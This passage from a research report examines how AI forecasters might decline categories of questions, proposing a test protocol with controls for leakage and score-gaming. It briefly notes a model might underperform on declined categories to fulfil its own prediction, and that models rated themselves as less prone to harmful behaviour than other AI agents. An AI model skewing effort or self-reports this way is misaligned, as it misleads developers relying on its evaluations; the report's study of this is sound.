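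TruthRL trains a model by rewarding right answers, penalizing wrong ones and giving zero for abstaining. Of the questions the trained model declined, the original model would have gotten 84.3% wrong. A filter on the original model did just as well, with 84.6% of the questions it declined being ones the model would have gotten wrong. The filter measured confidence by sampling several answers to each question and checking how far they disagreed in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

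Zhang and colleagues trained models only to answer correctly and added a filter afterwards. At equal coverage, their best version made fewer errors than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. Moving the filter's threshold also changed coverage easily, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings. A forecaster trained to decline could be similarly hard to adjust when its users' needs changed.

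All these studies use questions with known answers, so a wrong answer is a mistake. They support separating the forecast from the decision to publish it, but they can't show that a filter would find the categories where a forecaster has no skill.

### Dropping a whole category

No 2026 study found for this report describes a language-model forecaster that stops answering a category of questions because of its own record in that category, though such a study may exist. ForecastCompass keeps notes by category but always gives a forecast. *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting* (Xie and Alsinglawi, 2026) presents a method that withholds individual forecasts of numerical series such as electricity use, but the method does not use a language model.

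The nearest case is the system by Tiwari and colleagues, which learns from resolved questions how far language models should move an outside forecast. The models' combined weight was about 20% for the least active quarter of markets and crowds, and about 3% for the most active quarter, which almost removes the models from the forecast. If the outside forecast is 70% and all the models forecast 50%, the combined forecast is 66% at the 20% weight and 69.4% at the 3% weight, before a final recalibration.

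In this system, models measurably improved forecasts on Manifold and INFER, a crowd forecasting platform, but not on Polymarket or share prices. A model's past results were a better predictor than its stated confidence of whether it would beat the outside forecast on a question. Given one question where the model won and one where it lost, a measure based on past results ranked the win higher 68% of the time. The model's confidence did so at most 50% of the time, no better than chance.

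But a statistical program makes these decisions, and the language models never see their record. The system also had thousands of outcomes to learn from, far more than an agent in FutureSim had. If January's questions had the same mix of topics as the whole set, about 28 were about sport. If the skill score had a standard deviation of 0.5, which is only a guess, the average for sport would have a standard error of about 0.09. By February, the agent could have identified a category it forecast very badly, but it could not have told a weak one from bad luck.

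### What the scoring rewards

How often a forecaster should decline also depends on how it is scored. Metaculus ranks the bots in its tournaments by the sum of their peer scores, which compare each bot with the others on the same question, so a skipped question adds nothing. In spring 2026, the bots Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut both averaged about 18.3 points, but Atlas came second with 290 questions answered and Chestnut came fifth with 228. Two other bots had averages high enough for the top five but answered only 137 and 51 questions, and finished 21st and 41st. Metaculus chose this rule to encourage bots to answer more questions, and because a bot that answers few may owe its high average to luck.

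The rule still gives bots some reason to decline. If a bot averages −10 on 40 sports questions, skipping them adds 400 points, more than the gap between second and third place that spring. But bots are scored against each other, so if most are overconfident about sport, a bot that just states the base rate will beat them and gain by answering, even though it has no skill there.

Averaging scores over answered questions creates the opposite problem. Suppose a forecaster has 100 questions in each of three categories. It does slightly better than the base rate on rare events (0.045 against 0.0475), clearly better on politics (0.18 against 0.21), and worse on sport (0.26 against 0.24).

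| Policy | Average Brier score on answers (lower is better) | Average gain over the base rate on answers | Total gain over the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.162 | 0.004 | 1.25 |
| Decline sport | 0.113 | 0.016 | 3.25 |
| Answer only rare events | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| Answer only politics | 0.180 | 0.030 | 3.00 |

A forecaster gets the best average Brier score by answering only the questions on rare events, which are easy for everyone. It gets the best average gain by answering only the politics questions, which leaves out its small but real skill on rare events. Only the total gain is highest when the forecaster declines just the sport questions. Using total gain is equivalent to scoring each declined question as if the forecaster had given the base rate.

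That rule works only if the reference is good. ForecastBench fills in missing forecasts on dataset questions with 50%, so a forecaster that knows only a reliable base rate does better by answering than by leaving a gap. Announcing a penalty is also not enough if the forecaster cannot estimate its chances of being right. Qwen3-14B still answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions when its prompt stated the required confidence, and it lost points by doing so.

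## How to test whether the self-knowledge generalises

Suppose an AI forecaster stops forecasting sport after reviewing its record. Its average score will probably improve even if it is no worse at sport than other forecasters, because matches are hard for anyone to predict. To find out whether it has identified a weakness of its own, someone has to test it on new questions, including the sports questions it would otherwise skip.

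### Four claims

The claim that such self-knowledge generalises could mean that it holds for later questions in the same categories, for categories absent from the record, after the world changes, or after a new model replaces the old one, and each of these needs separate evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What counts as one observation |
|---|---|---|
| Later questions, same categories | Scores on questions forecast after the last outcome in the record | An event |
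| New categories | Expected and actual scores in categories left out of the record | A category |
| A changed world | Scores before and after a known change | A change |
| A new model | Scores of the old and new models on the same questions | A model |

The last column limits what a large test can show. A test with 2,000 questions in four new categories provides only four observations about new categories.

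Because one event can affect many later questions, Paleka and colleagues recommend using several test periods that don't overlap. They add that the forecast dates have to move with the resolution dates, or the same pending election could affect every period.

A language model may have the most to add in new categories, where a simple table of average scores has no entry, because it can reason that a new category resembles an old one. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested something similar on questions with known answers. They trained a model to predict whether other models' answers to exam questions were right, then tried it on trivia. It ranked the trivia answers by their chance of being right as well as a model trained on trivia did, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023. Recalibrating it on 5% of the trivia questions cut the error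 to 0.031. If forecasting is similar, a forecaster may correctly expect to do worse in one new category than in another, but it will need some outcomes from those categories to learn how much worse.

Large changes in the world are rare, so even a long test covers only a few. Some are scheduled, such as an election or a new method of compiling a statistic, so the developer can save the forecaster's list of weak categories beforehand. If the list is wrong after the change, the developer can measure how long the forecaster takes to correct it. Researchers could get more observations from simulated worlds like those of Lee and colleagues by changing the rules partway through and running the simulation again.

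To test whether self-knowledge carries over to a new model, the old and new models have to forecast the same questions in the same weeks. Otherwise a change in the world could be mistaken for a difference between the models. A list of weak categories can go out of date quickly, as happened with numeric questions in FutureEval. But some knowledge does carry over. Chang and colleagues found that one model's notes helped another, and the predictor built by Xiao and colleagues worked well on two models it wasn't trained on. On one of them, Phi-3-mini, its calibration error was 0.017, compared with 0.026 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. However, the better a list of weak categories fits a different model, the less specific it is to the original one.

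### The protocol

The steps below test the claim about later questions. With different questions or a different model, the same steps can test the other claims.

1. The developer fixes the categories, the method for making reference forecasts, and the exact version of the forecaster, including its search tools.
2. The model reads its record. Each entry has the question, its category, the model's forecast, the reference forecast and the outcome.
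3. The model commits in writing to the categories it will decline. For every category, it also states the gain it expects, which is the reference's average Brier score minus its own. The developer gives a dated copy to someone outside the project.
4. People who haven't seen the list write new questions and assign each to a category.
5. The model forecasts every question privately, in sessions where it can't see the list.
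6. The developer scores every forecast after the question's original deadline. For the comparison between policies, a declined question counts as a gain of zero.
7. The developer compares the model's choices with three controls that decline equally many questions.

The model should make its private forecasts without seeing its list of declined categories. Otherwise it might put less effort into those categories and so fulfil its own prediction that it would forecast them poorly.

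The written commitment protects against mistaking chance patterns for real ones. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked language models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. In the data used to set up the study, the models seemed to have some special knowledge of themselves, mostly in two of the evaluations. That advantage disappeared in the held-out test data, where it was −0.11 and +0.03 on a correlation scale for those two evaluations.

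Each control tests a different explanation for a good result. Declining questions at random shows how much a forecaster would gain just by answering fewer of them. If the model does no better than this, it gains nothing from choosing which questions to decline.

To test whether reading the record requires a language model, the developer can compare the model's choices with those of a simple statistical rule, such as declining questions in the categories with the worst average gain. Xu and colleagues call for comparisons of this kind throughout research on forecasting agents, because an improvement may come from some other part of the system. If the rule chooses as well as the model, the developer can still use the record to find the system's limits, but a spreadsheet is enough to do it.

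The last control gives the same model a record in which whole categories' results are shuffled, so that the average gain from elections might appear under sport. A model may decline sport questions because its training text described sport as unpredictable, without using its own results. If it chooses just as well with the shuffled record, its choices didn't come from the record. Shuffling individual outcomes works less well because it makes the model look unskilled in every category, especially where its forecasts were confident. Exchanging categories is easiest if the model is given average scores, since it might detect that individual forecasts no longer fit their questions. One shuffle can resemble the true record by luck, so the developer should try many.

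### An example with ten categories

Suppose a forecaster has 200 resolved questions in each of ten categories and chooses three categories to decline. It then privately forecasts 200 new questions in each of the ten. In the table, "model" means the model with its true record, and "shuffled" means the same model with one shuffled record.

| Category | Average gain in the record | Average gain on new questions | Declined by |
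|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | +0.040 | +0.030 | |
| Armed conflict | +0.025 | +0.010 | |
| Court cases | +0.020 | +0.025 | |
| Interest rates | +0.010 | +0.015 | |
| Health | +0.005 | −0.005 | |
| Technology | 0.000 | +0.010 | |
| Weather | −0.010 | −0.015 | model, shuffled |
| Sport | −0.020 | 0.000 | rule, shuffled |
| Film and music | −0.030 | −0.020 | model, rule |
| Share prices | −0.040 | −0.030 | model, rule, shuffled |

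The rule declines questions in the three categories with the worst record. The model declines weather instead of sport, because most of its losses in sport came from a single tournament.

| Policy | Total gain over the reference |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | 4.0 |
| Decline three categories at random, on average | 2.8 |
| Model with a shuffled record | 13.0 |
| Statistical rule | 14.0 |
| Model with its true record | 17.0 |

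There are 120 ways to decline three categories out of ten, and the model chose the best one. A random choice would do that less than 1% of the time. But when the model was given a shuffled record instead of its true results, it still chose one of the five best, which a random choice would do only about 4% of the time. That also beats random declining by the usual 5% standard, so a study that used only the random control would wrongly conclude that the model with the shuffled record had learned from its own results.

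The comparisons with the other two controls are inconclusive. The model beat the shuffled version by 4.0 because it declined film and music instead of sport. The other 1,600 questions don't affect the difference, since both versions treated them the same way. If the gain on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.25, as in earlier examples, the standard error over the remaining 400 questions is 5.0. The model's lead over the rule is 3.0, with the same standard error. A gap of 0.020 between two categories would reach two standard errors only with about 1,250 questions in each, so a developer would have to combine results from several seasons or models.

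The model's written expected gains help here because they provide ten numbers to check instead of three choices. A forecaster who expected no difference from the reference in any category would have had a typical error of 0.019, and one who expected every recorded gain to repeat would have had an error of 0.011. A forecaster who used partial pooling, with the constant of 156 from the earlier example, would have expected 56% of each recorded gain and had a typical error of 0.009. If the model's own expectations are no more accurate than that, reading the record in detail did not improve on using the averages alone.

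### Does the model know itself, or just its record?

A forecaster could do well in all these comparisons without any special access to itself, because another model might learn just as much from the same record. To check, the developer has two models, A and B, each read both records with the names removed and predict the gains of each record's owner. Comparing the two models on A's record alone would confuse self-knowledge with skill at reading records. The own-record advantage is

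½ × [(AA − BA) + (BB − AB)],

where AB is how accurately A predicts B's results from B's record, and the other terms follow the same pattern. If A is the better reader, AA and AB both rise and the effect cancels. If B's record is easier to read, BB and AB both rise, and that cancels too.

Blandfort and Pawar ran this test with six models on five of their evaluations. The models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their actual behavior when they read their own records and 0.25 when they read other models' records, so reading their own gave them no advantage. In the main experiment, a separate model that read the same records predicted the models' behavior better than they did themselves, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19.

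Xiao and colleagues found much the same for exam questions. After training on Llama3-70B's past results, Llama was right 77.6% of the time when predicting whether it would answer a question correctly. Qwen2.5-72B, trained on the same results, was right about Llama's answers 78.2% of the time.

*Looking Inward* (2024), an earlier study, found more self-knowledge. A model and a stronger one were both trained on facts about the first model's behavior, and the first model then predicted new facts about itself better than the stronger one did. But each prediction was about its response to a particular prompt, whereas a forecaster would have to predict its average performance over many questions.

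Testing whether a model has special knowledge of its own weaknesses is harder when other models share them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Their errors, measured as the stated probability minus the outcome, had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, and all three gave too much probability to yes. Spiro concludes that the models act like a single forecaster with some noise. If models A and B are weak in the same categories, B can predict A's weaknesses by describing its own, so the test can't show whether A knows anything about itself that B doesn't.

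But, as with the errors on Polymarket, the shared outcomes make the models look more alike than they are. If one forecaster always answered 20% and another always answered 80%, their errors would be perfectly correlated. Subtracting one error from the other removes the outcome and leaves the difference between the two forecasts. Spiro's published scores, biases and correlations imply that this difference had a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points, depending on the pair of models. The models often disagreed widely, so each could still have weak categories of its own.

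*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found some self-knowledge that was hidden because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own activity was generally no more useful, because any two models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of them. On the questions where only one model was right, the model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% for factual knowledge and none for mathematics. The factual advantage may be somewhat exaggerated, because on these questions the first model fails whenever the other succeeds, so signs that the other model will succeed mislead the classifier that relies on them.

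A forecasting test could avoid this problem by asking each reader to predict how much better or worse A will score than B in each category. Difficulty that affects both models cancels out, and nobody has to select questions by their outcomes.

A developer who only wants to know which categories of question a forecaster should decline doesn't need the forecaster to have special self-knowledge. If B can identify those categories from A's record as well as A can, the developer can use whichever available reader is most accurate. An outside reader may also judge A less favorably than A judges itself. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description of a situation, the models predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

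Training the forecaster on its record complicates the test. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict their own behavior, and the predictions improved. But the training also changed the behavior, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training. A developer who trains a forecaster to recognize its weak categories therefore has to score new forecasts that it makes after the training.

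### When past questions give away the answer

To save time, a developer may want to run the whole protocol on past events and tell the model to ignore what happened. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on nine models and 477 Metaculus questions, telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff, and the rest after all the cutoffs. If the instruction had worked, the models would have scored about equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap in scores between the two sets.

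The older questions weren't much easier. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on them and 0.243 on the newer ones. On questions from late 2024, a model trained on data from those months scored 0.136, and one with an earlier cutoff scored 0.204.

This leakage would badly distort a record broken down by category. After the instruction, the models still had an advantage of 0.111 on older questions about geopolitics, but only 0.010 on those about business. Li and colleagues suggest that models remember heavily reported events better. Suppose a forecaster's true Brier score is 0.24 in both subjects. On replayed questions it would score about 0.13 in geopolitics and 0.23 in business, so it might decline business questions and keep answering geopolitical ones, although it is equally good at both.

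The controls in the protocol would not catch this mistake. If both the record and the test consist of replayed questions, the model remembers geopolitics well in both. Its choices of which questions to decline would beat random choices and choices based on the shuffled record, so they would look like self-knowledge until the model faced new events. Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't help much either, because at least 98% of the reasoning the researchers checked contained no explicit reference to later events.

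Search engines can also leak information about outcomes, as Tao and colleagues found when they repeated their searches after the events. Even when pages have the right date, the order of the results can reflect later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020 and got pages about American politics near the top, although the date had no special political meaning until 2021. They also note that a model's weights can't contain anything from after its release date, though they may contain information from after its stated training cutoff. The safest test uses questions that are still open when the model makes its commitment. A developer who needs to replay them later can save the search results at the time of the forecast, as Tao and colleagues did.

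Removing questions afterwards because their answers may have leaked is a poor substitute. Spiro flagged 27% of the sample as probably leaked because all three models were confident and right on those questions. Without them, Claude's Brier score worsened from 0.161 to 0.212. But some of the flagged questions may have been easy rather than leaked, and a forecaster that learned from the filtered record would then underestimate its ability in categories with many easy questions.

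### Categories redrawn after scoring

A small change to a category can make a forecaster look more skilled than it is. Suppose a forecaster has an average gain of zero on 200 questions. If someone moves ten questions with a loss of 0.5 each into another category, the average gain on the remaining 190 rises to 0.026. That is almost as good as the forecaster's result on elections in the example above.

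Someone can move questions between categories without meaning to cheat, because many questions fit more than one. When Spiro had two language models sort the 568 Metaculus questions by subject, they agreed on 88%. At that rate, about 24 questions in a category of 200 would have a debatable label. ForecastCompass can add new subcategories after questions resolve. This is reasonable for organizing notes, but in a test of self-knowledge, the new questions need their labels before anyone knows the outcomes. A question that fits no existing category should go into an "other" group until the next round.

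### Easy questions that look like skill

In the protocol, the model predicts its gain over the reference because raw Brier scores would make the test too easy. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of 100 questions, one for each cardinal who might become pope. A forecaster that gives each cardinal 1% has a Brier score of 0.0099. A model could correctly predict that it will score about 0.01 using only the fact that almost all of the questions will resolve no.

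A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. Its Brier score is 0.0085, or 14% better than the base rate, although its calibration is worse. The two forecasters' raw scores are almost the same, and a test based on calibration would rank the one with no skill higher. For categories of rare events, the developer should therefore also report the gain as a percentage of the reference's score.

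Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's behavior often depends much more on the situation than on which model it is. The average behavior of other models correlated at 0.53 with a given model's behavior, higher than any method that asked the model about itself. Forecasters' raw scores probably follow the same pattern, since a hard category is hard for most of them. Measuring each gain against a reference removes much of this shared difficulty, but only if the reference is equally good in every category. If the base rates for health are out of date and those for elections are current, the forecaster will seem to be especially good at health questions.

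### What researchers have tried so far

Several parts of the protocol have published examples, mostly from tasks other than forecasting. The parts marked as proposals appear to be untested in forecasting.

| Part of the protocol | Published example |
|---|---|
| Learning from earlier outcomes and testing on later questions | Chang and colleagues, forecasting; Goel and colleagues, replayed forecasting |
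| Fixing the claims before scoring the test | Blandfort and Pawar, AI behavior |
| Comparing choices at equal coverage | Xiao and colleagues, exam questions |
| Testing on new categories | Xiao and colleagues, exam questions to trivia |
| Testing on a new model | Chang and colleagues, forecasting notes; Xiao and colleagues, exam questions |
| Comparing a model's reading of its own record with its reading of others' | Blandfort and Pawar, AI behavior |
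| Written list of declined categories, with expected gains | Proposal |
| Private forecasts on declined questions | Proposal |
| Statistical rule and shuffled record as controls for declining | Proposal |
| Testing across a known change in the world | Proposal |

A shortage of new questions need not delay a full test. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a system that wrote 1,499 questions in six days in the fall of 2025, before the outcomes were known. Other agents resolved them the following January. The researchers stored the background research for each question, so a model released later could forecast from the same evidence, which would also help in comparing an old forecaster with its replacement.

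The questions would need some changes for this purpose. They fell into 12 topics of 29 to 337 questions each, and only the largest topic had more than the roughly 280 questions needed for a gap of 0.03 to reach two standard errors. One topic was entirely about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, where a single agreement could settle many questions at once. A check of 100 questions also found that four had been resolved wrongly. If such errors are more common in one topic, they can make a forecaster look weak there even when its confident forecasts were correct, so people should check a sample from every topic before comparing scores.
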